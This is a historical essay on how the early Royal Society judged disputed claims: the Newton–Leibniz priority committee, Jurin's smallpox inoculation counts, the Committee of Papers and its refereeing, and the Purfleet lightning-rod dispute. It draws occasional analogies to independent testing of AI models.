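The dispute of 1712 concerned the calculus, the mathematics of continuously changing quantities. Newton developed his version in the 1660s but did not publish it. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz worked out his own in the 1670s and published it in 1684. Leibniz had been a Fellow since 1673 and exchanged mathematical letters with London through Oldenburg in the 1670s. He complained to the Society's secretary in March 1711, in *Gottfried Wilhelm von Leibniz to Hans Sloane*, about accusations that he had stolen Newton's work. One of his accusers was John Keill, an Oxford mathematician and a Fellow.

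Newton had been president since 1703. According to History of Information, Leibniz had asked the Society for a fair hearing, and Newton picked a committee of his own supporters and wrote its findings himself. Eleven men eventually sat on it: the astronomer Edmond Halley, the mathematicians William Jones, John Machin, Brook Taylor and Abraham de Moivre, the physician John Arbuthnot, Francis Robartes, William Burnet, Francis Aston, the Prussian diplomat Frederick Bonet, and Abraham Hill, who had helped draft the declaration in favour of Oldenburg 36 years earlier. The Society heard the three-page *Report of the committee of the Royall Society for inspecting the Books* on 24 April 1712 (1722 in its archive catalogue, evidently by mistake). The committee found that Newton was the first inventor and that Keill had done Leibniz no wrong.

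Its evidence was mostly old letters and papers, many from the files of Oldenburg and Collins. Collins had received a manuscript of Newton's on the subject in 1669, and Leibniz copied parts of it in 1676. Newton relied on a similar sequence of dates in *Several drafts of letters of Newton to Des Maizeaux*, written after Leibniz's death. On 15 April 1675, Oldenburg sent Leibniz a mathematical series that Gregory had discovered, and Leibniz acknowledged it on 20 May. Leibniz sent the same series to Newton in August 1676 and published it in 1682 without saying that he had received it from England or that Gregory had found it first.

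Letters like these are good evidence of what Leibniz had received and when, but they cannot establish what he had worked out for himself, because the evidence for that was in his own papers in Germany. The committee avoided this difficulty by asking who came first. Newton insisted in his drafts that this was the only real question, and that neither he nor the committee had ever accused Leibniz "of not finding the method by himself". But Leibniz had complained of being called a thief, and proving that Newton was first did not answer that complaint. In the same passage, Newton slipped into describing the committee's verdict as something "we have said".

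The Society published the report and the letters around the end of 1712 as the *Commercium Epistolicum*. Newton's review of it filled about fifty pages of the *Transactions* for January and February 1715. It appeared anonymously, as Wilkins notes in *Account of the Commercium Epistolicum*, and Newton referred to himself in it as "Mr Newton". Hall, in *Philosophers at War*, calls it the only narrative of the whole affair that either contestant wrote, and Newton's draft of part of it survives in Cambridge. Newton had written both the report and the review, but a reader in 1715 would have taken the review for a third party's opinion of an independent committee's work.

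Leibniz also used anonymity. In 1713 he circulated a leaflet containing the verdict of an unnamed "leading mathematician", who was his ally Johann Bernoulli. In a manuscript published by The Newton Project, Newton objected that "the judgment of a nameless Mathematician" was being set against the committee's. The objection was fair, but it applied equally to Newton's own review, which was also anonymous.

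All four safeguards were missing in 1712, but better procedure would probably not have changed the finding on priority. Historians agree that Newton had the calculus first and that Leibniz found it independently. A committee that had asked for Leibniz's papers could have recognized his independent discovery, and would then have had to tell Keill that he was wrong to suggest theft. Recusal mattered more here than in 1676, because Newton controlled the choice of judges, the wording of the verdict and the way the journal presented it. Outside judges would have been hard to find, because few people could follow the mathematics and the best of them on the Continent, such as Bernoulli, were on Leibniz's side. Rival AI developers would be in the same position if they judged one another's models. A panel with members named by each side might have been the best option.

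### Why the letters outlasted the verdicts

Later readers could revise both judgements because the dated documents survived. The 1676 minutes list who attended, so anyone can see that Oldenburg sat with the Council that cleared him. The *Commercium* was a partisan selection, but it printed letters as well as conclusions, so a reader who distrusted the committee could check its reasoning against the letters.

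The keeper of the records could also have a stake in a dispute. After Oldenburg died in 1677, Hooke, who had accused him, became secretary and took charge of his papers. Antiques Trade Gazette's *The Secretary's Minutes* describes Hooke's notes, which resurfaced in 2006. They combine a long transcript of earlier proceedings with sharp remarks about people he thought had stolen his ideas, including those about watch springs. But Hooke could not have quietly rewritten the correspondence about the watch, because Huygens had kept Oldenburg's letters, which are now in Leiden.

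## James Jurin's collection of smallpox inoculation results in the 1720s

James Jurin, a physician and mathematician, became the Royal Society's secretary in 1721, while Newton was president. He wanted to know whether inoculation against smallpox was less dangerous than smallpox itself. Like Oldenburg, he gathered reports by letter from many correspondents, but he asked them all the same questions and added up their answers. This was the closest the early Society came to a central check on claims about safety.

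### The quarrel over inoculation

Inoculation meant giving someone smallpox on purpose. An operator took matter from the pustules of a person with a mild case and put it into small cuts in the patient's arm or leg. The patient usually fell ill about a week later, often mildly. Most people believed that nobody caught smallpox twice. Guerrini explains in *Smallpox in the archives* that people in Turkey, China and parts of Africa already knew the practice. Vaccination, which uses cowpox, came only in the 1790s.

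In April 1721 Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, who had seen inoculation in Constantinople, had the surgeon Charles Maitland inoculate her daughter in England. That August Maitland inoculated six prisoners at Newgate in London, who had agreed in return for pardons, and all six survived. Two daughters of the Prince of Wales were inoculated in April 1722. That month a three-year-old boy, William Spencer, died after Maitland inoculated him, and a servant of Lord Bathurst died in May.

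The clergyman Edmund Massey preached in July that inoculation was a diabolical attempt to interfere with providence. The James Lind Library, a website on the history of testing treatments, summarises the medical objections of William Wagstaffe, a London hospital physician and Fellow of the Society. He argued that the inoculated disease was not true smallpox and that it would spread. He also complained that the trials were unfair because most of the patients were children, who he thought seldom died of smallpox anyway, and that inoculators' techniques differed too much for anyone to compare their results.

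### Thomas Nettleton's tallies

Thomas Nettleton, a physician in Halifax, Yorkshire, began inoculating in December 1721. By June 1722, when he wrote to Jurin in *A Letter from the Same Learned and Ingenious Gentleman*, he had also asked how many people in nearby towns had caught smallpox naturally and how many had died. Halifax, Rochdale and Leeds together had 270 deaths in 1,245 cases, or nearly 22%. He noted that the disease had been unusually mild in Halifax that season and unusually deadly in Leeds, which was a good reason to count in more than one town.

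In December Nettleton sent a longer list, printed in *Part of a Letter from Dr. Nettleton, Physician at Halifax*. It recorded 636 deaths in 3,405 natural cases, about 19%, and none among the 61 people he had inoculated. Sixty-one cases were too few to show that inoculation was harmless. If the true risk of death had been 5%, there would still have been about a 4% chance of seeing no deaths. But at the natural death rate, seeing none would have been almost impossible, so even this small series was evidence that inoculation was less deadly than natural smallpox, provided that the two groups were otherwise alike.

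Nettleton reported zero deaths by leaving one out, and he told readers so. He had described the case in April in *A Letter from Dr. Nettleton, Physician at Halifax in Yorkshire*. The Symson family had a child dying of a virulent smallpox and asked him to inoculate their other three. He warned the parents beforehand that any child who fell ill before the seventh day must have caught the disease already. One girl fell ill on the second day and died on the seventh. Nettleton had stated his test before he knew the result, which made the exclusion more credible than an excuse made afterwards, but he was still the one deciding whether a death among his own patients counted.

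### Jurin's first count

Jurin read his own paper to the Society in January 1723. In *A Letter to the Learned Dr. Caleb Cotes-Worth*, he listed 182 people inoculated in England. Opponents blamed inoculation for two deaths that its supporters attributed to other causes. Jurin counted both as inoculation deaths "to avoid dispute", which made the risk of death 1 in 91.

Jurin estimated the risk of dying from natural smallpox using London's bills of mortality, the published lists of burials by cause. Over 42 years, smallpox accounted for 72 of every 1,000 burials, or about 1 in 14. He used these figures to answer people who said it was madness to risk inoculation when they might never catch smallpox. He first set aside 386 of every 1,000 burials, which were stillbirths or deaths from conditions that killed only very young children. That left 72 smallpox deaths among 614 people, or about 2 in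 17. The 614 included people who had never caught smallpox, so the figure already allowed for the chance of escaping it. If fewer people had caught the disease, a larger share of them must have died to produce the same number of deaths.

Jurin also compared deaths from natural and inoculated smallpox in the same places. In Chichester, Haverfordwest, and Yorkshire and its neighbourhood, natural smallpox killed 856 of 4,626 people in about a year. In and around those places, none of the 82 people who had smallpox by inoculation died.

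### What he asked, and how he treated disputed deaths

After that paper Jurin appealed publicly for more cases, and the Society received over 120 letters. His next report, *An Account of the Success of Inoculating the Small Pox*, appeared in 1724 as a sixpenny pamphlet. Moxham (2013) observes that medical researchers in this period had to defend their work in the popular press as well as in the learned journal. The pamphlet ended with a notice asking every practitioner to keep a register and record, for each patient:

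- the name, age and place;
- how the practitioner performed the operation;
- the days on which the patient fell ill and the eruption appeared;
- the kind of smallpox that followed;
- the outcome.

If inoculation did not produce true smallpox, Jurin asked whether any other eruption had appeared and whether the cuts had become inflamed. If the patient died, even after the smallpox had gone, he asked for a full account, attested if necessary by close relatives or other credible witnesses. Reports were due in January or February so that he could publish in the spring. He promised to report results "bad as well as good" and offered to show the original letters to anyone who doubted him.

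The 1724 account covered 474 people and named 36 operators, including surgeons, apothecaries, a clergyman and two women. Inoculation produced smallpox in 440 patients, an imperfect form in five, and no useful effect in 29. Jurin counted nine deaths suspected to be from inoculation, a risk of about 1 in 49.

Jurin included a death if either side had blamed inoculation for it. He printed the victim's name and, in most cases, the inoculator's own account. Inoculation may not have caused some of the nine deaths. Francis Bacon, aged 17, was inoculated twice without effect and died of a fever about three months later. Mary Waller, aged five, fell ill on the fourth day, so she had probably caught smallpox before she was inoculated. Jurin set out the arguments for excluding such cases and gave readers a table for calculating the risk themselves. Excluding four deaths gave a risk of about 1 in 88,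 and excluding eight gave 1 in 440.

This rule kept the inoculators' explanations, which were not always impartial, from affecting the total. Claudius Amyand, the king's surgeon, blamed the death of a girl named Miss Rolt partly on earlier illnesses and on her "irregular Life". In the same year, Francis Howgrave's reply to Jurin, *Reasons against the inoculation of the small-pox*, gave a different account, attested by the girl's mother. Jurin had already included her in the total, so the dispute did not change it.

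The rule was also stricter on inoculation than on natural smallpox. If someone recovered from natural smallpox and then died of a disease it had brought on, the bills listed the later disease as the cause. When the same thing happened after inoculation, Jurin counted the death against inoculation.

Jurin's lists still had gaps. The 1724 account includes three people inoculated in London in April 1722 who had died by the end of June, so his earlier total of two was at least one short. The account omits the Symson girl, although the *Transactions* had printed her case and Jurin counted Mary Waller, whose case raised the same doubt. Jurin had let Nettleton's exclusion of the girl stand, even though adding her would have changed the risk only from 1 in 49 to 1 in 44.

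Guerrini describes Jurin as a supporter of inoculation, and he dedicated the 1724 account to the Princess of Wales, whose daughters had been inoculated. Because he was not neutral, readers had good reason to want the case histories and the offer to inspect his papers. James Lind Library's *James Jurin* adds that he sought out cases that cast doubt on inoculation's safety.

### How many deaths would practitioners have had to hide?

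Jurin published further accounts for 1724, 1725 and 1726. He lost the secretaryship at the end of 1727, and the new president, Hans Sloane, had a librarian, Johann Gaspar Scheuchzer, who prepared the last report. Scheuchzer's *An account of the success of inoculating the small-pox in Great Britain* appeared in 1729, with foreign results in a separate appendix. His British totals, as reproduced by the James Lind Library, were 897 people inoculated from 1721 to 1728, of whom 17 were "supposed to have died". Natural smallpox had killed 3,008 of 18,229 people, or 16.5%.

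*Mortality data, risk probability, and the psychology of assent in the enlightenment* (Spadafora, 2021) gives separate tallies for patients in whom inoculation produced full smallpox. There were 14 deaths among 724 of these patients up to 1726 and three among 121 in the next two years. The combined 17 deaths among 845 patients agree with the British total.

Seventeen deaths in 897 is 1.9%. The obvious worry is that practitioners reported their successes and kept quiet about their failures. Suppose that natural smallpox killed 15% of those who caught it, and that practitioners hid *x* further inoculations, all of them fatal. The two death rates would match when

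(17 + *x*) / (897 + *x*) = 0.15

which gives *x* ≈ 138. Practitioners would have had to hide about eight deaths for every one that Jurin and Scheuchzer counted. If they had instead reported deaths as recoveries, the total would have stayed at 897 and they would have needed about 118 false reports.

Concealment on that scale is hard to believe, because four operators had performed 278 of the first 474 inoculations, and opponents and newspapers were looking for deaths. One of Jurin's correspondents, Edward Edlin, thought the public heard of every failure while successes were "buryed in silence". If he was right, the missing reports were mostly of successes, and inoculation may have looked more dangerous than it was.

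Jurin could not rule out concealment, however, because his scheme was voluntary and practitioners reported after they knew the outcome. A practitioner with a bad year could choose not to write, much as a company could quietly withdraw from a joint report on AI models. Isaac Massey, an opponent of inoculation who was Edmund's uncle and apothecary to the Christ's Hospital school in London, had proposed a better safeguard against selective reporting in 1722. He wanted every inoculated person to be required to enter a register, which would record the outcome and any later smallpox.

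The answer to the sum also depends heavily on the danger with which inoculation is compared:

| Danger used for comparison | Death rate | Hidden deaths needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural smallpox, Scheuchzer's total | 16.5% | 157 |
| Natural smallpox, rounded down | 15% | 138 |
| Lifetime risk after infancy, Jurin's estimate | 2 in 17 | 100 |
| Lifetime risk from birth, Jurin's estimate | 1 in 14 | 51 |
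| Natural smallpox with good care, Isaac Massey's estimate | 1 in 40 | 6 |

If Massey's estimate was right, half a dozen unreported deaths would have wiped out the advantage.

### The critics and Jurin's replies

In a published letter to Jurin in 1723, Massey argued that inoculators chose healthy patients who could afford care, while the bills of mortality included poor and sick people who had little or none. He believed that over half of London's smallpox victims were of this "helpless Sort". For a fair comparison, he wrote, the patients' circumstances "must and ought to be as near as may be on a Par". He later supported his figure of 1 in 40 with cases aged 5 to 18 from the school and his own practice. He also pointed out that people confused smallpox with measles and other diseases.

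This was the strongest objection to Jurin's conclusion, and he did not answer it in his 1724 account. He mentioned Massey in that account as an "ingenious Friend" who had seen someone catch smallpox twice. He also reported the inoculators' argument for excluding unhealthy patients. Excluding them would have made the comparison less fair, since the natural cases included unhealthy people too.

Jurin's own figures allow a partial answer. Among the 278 people aged 5 to 20 in his 1724 table, four died, or about 1 in 70. That is lower than Massey's 1 in 40 for nearly the same ages, so inoculation still looks safer, but by much less than Jurin's headline numbers suggest, and four deaths are too few to be sure. Results from Boston, in New England, are better evidence. During the 1721 epidemic, operators there inoculated both weak and strong people, including pregnant women. The physician Zabdiel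 Boylston lost six of 247 patients, or 2.4%, while natural smallpox killed 841 of 5,742 townspeople, nearly 15%. Boylston's patients may have had better care than their neighbours, but the choice of healthy subjects cannot explain most of that gap.

Critics also objected that inoculated people could infect others. A newspaper noted that smallpox deaths in London had risen from 2,167 in 1722 to 3,271 in 1723, which it called "the Year of Inoculation". Jurin replied that practitioners had inoculated 63 people in London in the first year and 68 in the second. The deaths in 1723 implied about 20,000 natural cases, so inoculation accounted for roughly one case in 300. He added that smallpox deaths had made up a similar or larger share of burials in several years before inoculation arrived.

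That answer was good for London, where smallpox was already everywhere, but weaker for a small town, where a single inoculated person might start an outbreak. Nettleton had granted that the inoculated disease was infectious, and Jurin's tables did not record whom the patients infected. By his figures, inoculating 100 people would cause about two deaths and prevent about twelve. If those 100 people gave smallpox to 60 others who would otherwise have escaped it, the extra deaths would cancel the benefit. Writers were still disputing this point in the early nineteenth century. *On the Contagion of Inoculated Small-Pox* cites evidence that towns with inoculation had more smallpox deaths, while *Mr. Franks, on Variolous Contagion* quotes the opposite conclusion, also drawn from the bills of mortality.

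Jurin counted only deaths, leaving out boils and other injuries because nobody could collect complete records of them for natural smallpox. This kept the comparison simple but hid harms that patients cared about, such as the painful swellings Nettleton's letters describe in several children. Jurin also admitted that it would take much longer to establish whether inoculation gave lasting protection. He knew of no one who had caught smallpox after a successful inoculation, but neither he nor Scheuchzer followed patients for long enough to be certain.

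Inoculation was slow to gain acceptance despite these figures. Spadafora notes that it became less popular in the years after the last report, and the James Lind Library dates inoculation's secure place in English medicine to the smallpox epidemic of 1752.

### Why the count was persuasive

Jurin had hundreds of inoculations and thousands of natural smallpox cases to count. Both sides could agree on whether a patient had died, even when they disagreed about the cause. The death rate from natural smallpox was about eight times the rate from inoculation, a difference too large to be explained by a few missing reports and some doubtful diagnoses.

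A developer's claim that its model poses a low risk of catastrophe has none of these advantages. Testers have no series of catastrophes to count, and they often disagree about whether a model's behaviour in an experiment is a sign of danger. Without a measured rate of harm, nobody can say how large an error in the evidence would have to be to reverse the conclusion. Claims about particular safeguards are easier to check by counting, as Jurin did. Testers can send a filter thousands of dangerous requests and count how many it blocks, although they must still judge which of the answers that get through would help an attacker.

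## The Committee of Papers and the rule against endorsing findings

Jurin edited the *Philosophical Transactions* while he was secretary, as Oldenburg had done, and the journal remained the secretary's own responsibility until 1752. Few readers understood this. The journal's contents increasingly came from the Society's meetings, so people assumed that the Society endorsed them. In 1709, after remarks in some papers had given offence, the journal's *Advertisement* tried to correct that impression by telling readers that such remarks came only from the writers, "without receiving any Authority from the Royal Society".

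### John Hill's attack

John Hill was a botanist, apothecary and actor who had failed to become a Fellow. In *A Review of the Works of the Royal Society* (1751), he mocked weak papers from as far back as 1665. One was a 1703 report on catching waterfowl in Ceylon, where the hunter waded in up to his neck with a clay pot over his head and pulled the birds under by their feet. Hill solemnly proposed increasingly silly improvements. He also made some serious criticisms, and complained that the journal published trivial observations by friends of the president, Martin Folkes.

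Moxham and Fyfe point out that the attack worked because readers assumed the Society had examined everything in the journal. After decades of unsuccessful denials, the Society had little hope of correcting that assumption.

Soon after Hill's book appeared, Cromwell Mortimer, the secretary who edited the journal, died suddenly, and Folkes had long been ill. The Council could therefore change the system without blaming either man, and in January 1752 it took over the journal's finances and editing. The Council's 21 members became the Committee of Papers, and the journal had no official editor again until 1990.

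The Society could have appointed an editor and supervised him, as other periodicals did. Moxham and Fyfe think it preferred a committee because no single idle or incompetent editor could damage it, and because critics could no longer blame the president or a secretary for a bad choice. But the change made Hill's accusation partly true, because the Society now did choose what appeared in the journal. It had to explain what its choice meant.

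### How the committee chose papers

Before a paper reached the committee, a Fellow had to communicate it, which meant vouching for it, and the president and other officers had to give it time at a meeting. These steps kept out obvious nonsense, such as designs for perpetual motion machines.

The committee met about every six weeks and considered papers in the order the Society had heard them. Members worked from abstracts and voted by secret ballot, without discussion, so no one person could sway the rest. *Learned Organizations*, a chapter of Jungnickel and McCormmach's (2016) biography of the chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish, lists the possible decisions: to print, not to print, to withdraw or to postpone. The committee could refer a postponed paper to one or two members. The rules also allowed it to consult any Fellow "well-skilled" in the subject, but the minutes record only five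 such referrals between 1780 and 1815. There may have been many more by word of mouth. Joseph Banks, president from 1778 to 1820, often asked for private opinions and was free to ignore them.

Under silent voting, a member who noticed a mistake could not warn the others before they voted. In 1789 the committee ordered the printing of a paper on a new way to find differences of longitude. Cavendish took his objections to the Council, which asked the committee to reconsider. The two bodies had the same members, so his appeal in effect opened the discussion that the committee's rules forbade.

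The collective judgement may also have come from a small group. Jungnickel and McCormmach found that, on average, fewer than seven of the Council's 21 members attended its meetings in the later eighteenth century. If the committee attracted similar numbers, four votes could have decided whether a paper was printed.

In the decades around 1800, the *Transactions* printed about 65% of the papers read at meetings. The committee had reason to be generous because many Fellows lived too far from London to attend and relied on the journal to learn what they had missed. Rejecting a paper also implied criticism of the Fellow who had vouched for it, and rejecting many would have suggested that the meetings were dull.

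### The printed notice

From 1752 to 1957 every part of the *Transactions* opened with a notice explaining what the committee's approval meant. An early version, the Royal Society's *Advertisement*, admitted that it had been the "common opinion" that the Society published the journal. The *Front Matter* for 1817 attributes the committee's creation to the Society's growth and the larger number of papers, and does not mention Hill.

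According to the notice, the committee chose papers because their subjects were important and unusual, or for the "advantageous manner of treating them". It did not vouch for "the certainty of the facts, or propriety of the reasonings", which rested on the authors' credibility. The notice also set a wider rule that the Society would never give its opinion "as a Body, upon any subject, either of Nature or Art", and the chair's thanks to an author were only a courtesy.

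The Society insisted on this because people who showed it their inventions often announced in the newspapers that they had met with "the highest applause and approbation". In the notice, the Society complained that the public had sometimes believed them, "to the dishonour of the Society". An AI company that mentions an outside test in its advertising can give the same impression of approval, even if the testers reached no conclusion about safety.

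The Society called this an established rule in its notice, but had not always followed it. Forty years earlier it had published a committee's finding that Newton invented the calculus before Leibniz. Perhaps its officers thought a question of priority was different from a question about nature.

The Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris took the opposite approach. It appointed members to examine discoveries and inventions that outsiders submitted, and they wrote a joint report giving the Academy's judgement, from which an author could learn what they thought of his argument. The Academy acted as the official head of French science, and its reports could help an inventor obtain a patent. In London, the committee counted individual votes and gave no reasons, so an author learned only whether the Society would print his paper.

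### Referees, from 1832

In 1830 two Fellows attacked the committee in print. The mathematician Charles Babbage published an earlier reform committee's recommendation that members have enough time to examine papers carefully, and that they write to authors when necessary. The physician Augustus Bozzi Granville argued that science had become too specialised for 21 people, who seldom all attended, to judge every subject.

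The Society's new president, the Duke of Sussex, announced a remedy in November 1832. The *Transactions* would print a paper only after at least one member of the Council had examined it and written a report. He said the rule followed the practice in Paris, where he thought the reports were often more valuable than the papers.

The Society had already begun to try out public reports. Physics Today (2017) describes how William Whewell, a Cambridge scholar, proposed printing the reports in the *Proceedings*, a new journal of the Society's meetings. He hoped they would encourage discussion and give the journal something to print. The Royal Society's *Transparency and equity have become central values in modern academic publishing* (2023) shows one such report, from April 1832, in which Samuel Hunter Christie and John Bostock jointly assessed a paper by Michael Faraday, who was studying electricity.

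Within a year the Society had stopped both commissioning joint reports and publishing them. Referees could have trouble agreeing. Whewell wrote the first report with the astronomer John Lubbock, and according to ACSH's *The Surprising History of Peer Review*, they soon reached very different conclusions about the paper. Out of politeness, referees were also willing to publish only strong praise. Two busy people might spend weeks agreeing on a report about a mediocre paper, and the Society would then keep the report private. From the published reports, readers could learn which papers the referees admired but not the weaknesses of the rest.

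From then on, referees usually reported separately, and the Society kept their names and reports confidential. Secrecy let referees criticise colleagues freely, but authors resented it. In 1871 Charles Piazzi Smyth, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, complained in *Nature* about "secret judgements" after the Society rejected his paper. He knew the gist of the objections, but not who had made them.

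Secrecy also hid possible conflicts of interest. The physicist George Gabriel Stokes, who became secretary in 1854, standardised refereeing after a public row about favouritism. Physics Today's *What it was like to be peer reviewed in the 1860s* describes how he handled one paper on heat. Stokes chose himself and his closest friend, William Thomson, as the two referees. They were excellent judges of the physics but hardly independent of each other.

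By the 1850s the *Transactions* printed only about 30% of the papers the Society received. Many papers now appeared in shortened form in the *Proceedings*, and Fyfe estimates that from the 1850s onwards the Society rejected about 10% of papers outright. The committee sent only around half of all papers to referees, because it used referees mainly to decide which papers deserved the longer and more expensive form of publication.

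### Waterston's paper on gases

In 1845 the Society received a paper from J. J. Waterston, a little-known British engineer. He treated a gas as a great many tiny elastic particles in constant motion, an idea that became the basis of the kinetic theory of gases. Gibson's *Perils of Peer Review* reports that the referee called the paper "nothing but nonsense". The Society did not print it, and the credit went to others who developed similar ideas an estimated ten to fifteen years later, according to Gibson.

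The manuscript survived because the Society kept the papers it rejected. Lord Rayleigh, a physicist and then the Society's secretary, found it in the archive and had it printed in the *Transactions* in 1892, 47 years late. He blamed the caution of learned societies as well as a bad referee. Such a society, he wrote, "naturally hesitates to admit into its printed records matter of uncertain value", and so was a poor channel for speculative work by an unknown author.

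The Society had promised in its notice to select papers for their importance and leave the truth of their contents to the authors. By that standard, the referee had asked the wrong question. Waterston's subject was plainly important, and the notice would have protected the Society if his reasoning had been wrong. But once referees began to treat a place in the *Transactions* as a mark of quality, they had a reason to avoid printing anything that might later embarrass the Society, and in this case they were unwilling to take the risk that the disclaimer allowed.

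One famous mistake cannot show how often referees were wrong. Historians know about Waterston because his theory succeeded, while the many papers that deserved rejection attract little attention. As in the disputes over the watch and the calculus, later readers could revise the verdict because there was a dated record, but that record did not help the physicists who could have used his paper in the 1840s.

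### The gunpowder at Purfleet

The Society made exceptions to its rule when the government wanted advice. In July 1772 the Board of Ordnance, which supplied the army and navy with weapons, asked the Society how to protect its gunpowder stores at Purfleet, on the Thames east of London, from lightning. A lightning strike had recently blown up a powder store at Brescia in Italy and destroyed much of the town.

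The Society had done similar work before, advising St Paul's Cathedral on lightning conductors in 1769. When lightning later struck the cathedral, the Society's inspectors found that the builders had left gaps in the metal and let it rust, according to the University of St Andrews' *The Acts of God Committee*.

For Purfleet, the Society appointed Cavendish, the physician William Watson, J. Robertson, Benjamin Wilson and Benjamin Franklin, the American who had proposed lightning rods about twenty years earlier. They visited the site and reported on 21 August. *A Report of the Committee Appointed by the Royal Society* described five brick buildings, each about 160 feet long, with powder barrels piled up to the point where the arched ceiling began. Each barrel had four copper hoops, and iron bars came down through the arches among the barrels, so lightning could have jumped from bar to hoop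 and set off the powder. Workmen were already removing the bars on the advice of other Fellows.

The committee recommended a metal path from above the roof to permanently wet ground:

- At each end of every store, workmen should dig a well deep enough to hold at least four feet of water.
- A lead pipe should run from the bottom of the well to the surface and join an iron bar an inch and a half thick.
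- The bar should rise ten feet above the ridge of the roof and end in a sharp copper point.
- Metal should connect the bars to the lead along the ridge, so that lightning could pass easily to the ground from either end.

Wilson agreed with everything except the sharp points. Franklin believed a point could quietly draw off a cloud's electricity before lightning struck. Wilson thought a point was "soliciting the lightning" and might cause a stroke that would not otherwise have happened. He wanted rounded ends, which he said would carry lightning away equally well without attracting it. The Society printed his dissent directly after the report, below the other four members' signatures.

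This was unusually open for a body that disliked public controversy, but it did not make the committee neutral. Franklin was judging his own invention, and Wilson had published his objections to pointed rods in 1764. Franklin also supplied evidence. His paper in favour of long pointed rods, *Experiments, Observations, and Facts*, states that it was read to the committee on 27 August, six days after the date on the report. Either one of the dates is wrong or the committee was still hearing evidence after signing its report.

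Wilson set out his case at greater length in a letter to the Surveyor-General of the Ordnance, which the Society printed as *Observations upon Lightning, and the Method of securing Buildings from its Effects*. The other four, including Franklin and Watson, replied in December in *A Letter to Sir John Pringle*, addressed to the Society's president. They wrote that they had considered Wilson's objections and "find no reason to change our opinion", but did not explain why. The Board put up pointed rods.

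### The strike of 1777

On 15 May 1777 lightning hit the Board House at Purfleet, where the Board's officers met. *Sundry Papers Relative to an Accident from Lightning at Purfleet*, by Watson, Cavendish and colleagues, consists mostly of the letters and reports that followed. The storekeeper, Edward Nickson, reported that the lightning had struck an iron cramp holding together the stones along the top of the wall. It knocked off about a square foot of stone and a brick. None of the powder exploded. The rod on the roof was 46 feet from the damage and showed no sign that lightning had touched it.

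Four Fellows inspected the house in June. They found that the lightning had crossed seven inches of wet stone, brick and mortar between the cramp and a lead plate. The plate was connected to the gutter, part of the path to the ground, and they could trace no damage beyond it. They concluded that the metal had worked as intended and recommended connecting all the cramps to it.

Wilson dissented again. He quoted Franklin's earlier statement that buildings with metal roofs and metal pipes running into the ground "are never hurt by lightning", because the lightning always passes through the metal and not the walls. Wilson told the Society there was "no getting rid of the fact" that at Purfleet it had passed through a wall.

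Wilson was right that Franklin's statement was too strong. But the strike was poor evidence against pointed rods, because the lightning had missed the rod and nobody could tell whether the point had drawn the cloud's electricity towards the house. The strike was better evidence for the part of the 1772 advice that everyone accepted, because a short gap in the metal had caused the damage and the continuous metal beyond it had probably prevented worse damage.

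### Wilson's artificial cloud

Wilson then tried to reproduce the accident indoors. The Board paid for the experiments, and George III came to watch. Wilson hung a 155-foot cylinder of tinfoil-covered drums in the Pantheon, a large assembly hall in London, and connected it to 4,800 feet of wire. He charged this artificial cloud with an electrical machine. He placed a model of the Board House beneath it, at a scale of one-third of an inch to the foot. A falling weight pulled the model along a track at four or five miles an hour, his estimate of the speed of a slow thundercloud.

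When the model carried a long pointed rod, a spark jumped to the rod from nearly five inches away, but with a rounded rod of the same length, the model passed without a spark. In six pairs of measurements made by a different method, sparks reached the point from 2 to 6.5 inches away, but reached the rounded end only from less than an inch. Wilson concluded that pointed rods attracted strokes that rounded rods would avoid.

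His apparatus left several doubts. At the model's scale, five inches represented 15 feet, so his cloud passed far closer to the roof than a real one would. He judged how much electricity remained in the cylinder by touching it and comparing the shocks. He also admitted that one spark removed most of its charge, whereas a thundercloud could strike repeatedly. In one trial a spark reached the rounded rod from a distance only a quarter of an inch shorter than for the pointed one, but he gave this result little weight because he had measured the distances more accurately elsewhere.

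The Board sent Wilson's paper to the Society and asked for its "instructions". On 12 March 1778 a committee of nine replied. Its members included Watson, Cavendish, the chemist Joseph Priestley and the president, Sir John Pringle. They thought it "very improbable" that lightning would damage the stores as they stood, but recommended more rods, and lead over the whole of each roof for the greatest security. They said the rods should be "as acutely pointed as possible". They called Wilson's experiments and reasons "inconclusive", again without explaining why.

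Five of the nine had signed one of the reports that Wilson was challenging: Watson and Cavendish in 1772, and William Henley, Timothy Lane and Edward Nairne in 1777. Henley had also published *Experiments concerning the different Efficacy of pointed and blunted Rods*, which he read to the Society in 1773 after supervising the installation of a pointed conductor on a London chapel. Few people in England understood electricity as well as these men, but a committee without them would have been freer to say that the earlier advice was wrong.

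The best published analysis of the disagreement was by Musgrave, another dissenter. In *Reasons for Dissenting from the Report of the Committee*, which the Society heard in June 1778, he compared Wilson's results with Nairne's contrary ones and argued that both could be correct. When electricity builds up slowly, a point drains it away before a spark can form. When a large charge arrives suddenly, the point cannot drain it in time, and the spark jumps to the point from farther away than to a ball. Musgrave supported this with a small machine that passed electricity across a gap between two metal conductors. Sparks jumped farther to the point than to the ball when the gap was wide, and farther to the ball when it was narrow.

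On this account, the right rod for Purfleet depended on whether clouds usually gathered slowly overhead or arrived fully charged on a strong wind. Neither side had measured which was more common. The committee could fairly call Wilson's experiments "inconclusive", but Nairne's were equally so, and the committee had more confidence in sharp points than its evidence justified.

By this time the dispute had also become political. Franklin had returned to America in 1775 and joined the revolt against Britain. The Royal Collection Trust's *A short view of electricity* states that in 1777 the king declared Wilson's design the winner and ordered it for the royal residences and for Purfleet. If he did, nobody seems to have carried out the order at Purfleet by March 1778, when the committee recommended new rods like the pointed ones "already erected". A later version of the story, quoted in Little's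 *Points or knobs on lightning rods* (2007), places the king's knobs at Kew Palace in 1780. Whatever he ordered, the committee had contradicted an opinion favoured by the king, the Society's patron. That is good evidence that the committee was independent of him, but it doesn't show that it was independent of Franklin's friends.

The Society returned to the question in June 1796, 24 years after the first report, when Cavendish and the physician Charles Blagden sent Banks another. The Society's archive lists it as *Official report on the lightning conductors at Purfleet*.

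### Prudence or evasion?

In 1752, the journal was prudent and honest to refuse to endorse papers. The committee voted on abstracts and repeated no experiments, so it had no basis for telling readers that a result was true. The rule also let it print strange or unfinished work. If the Society had endorsed some papers, readers would have taken its silence about the others as a sign of doubt. The UK AI Security Institute is similarly modest about what its tests can establish, so it refuses to certify AI models as safe.

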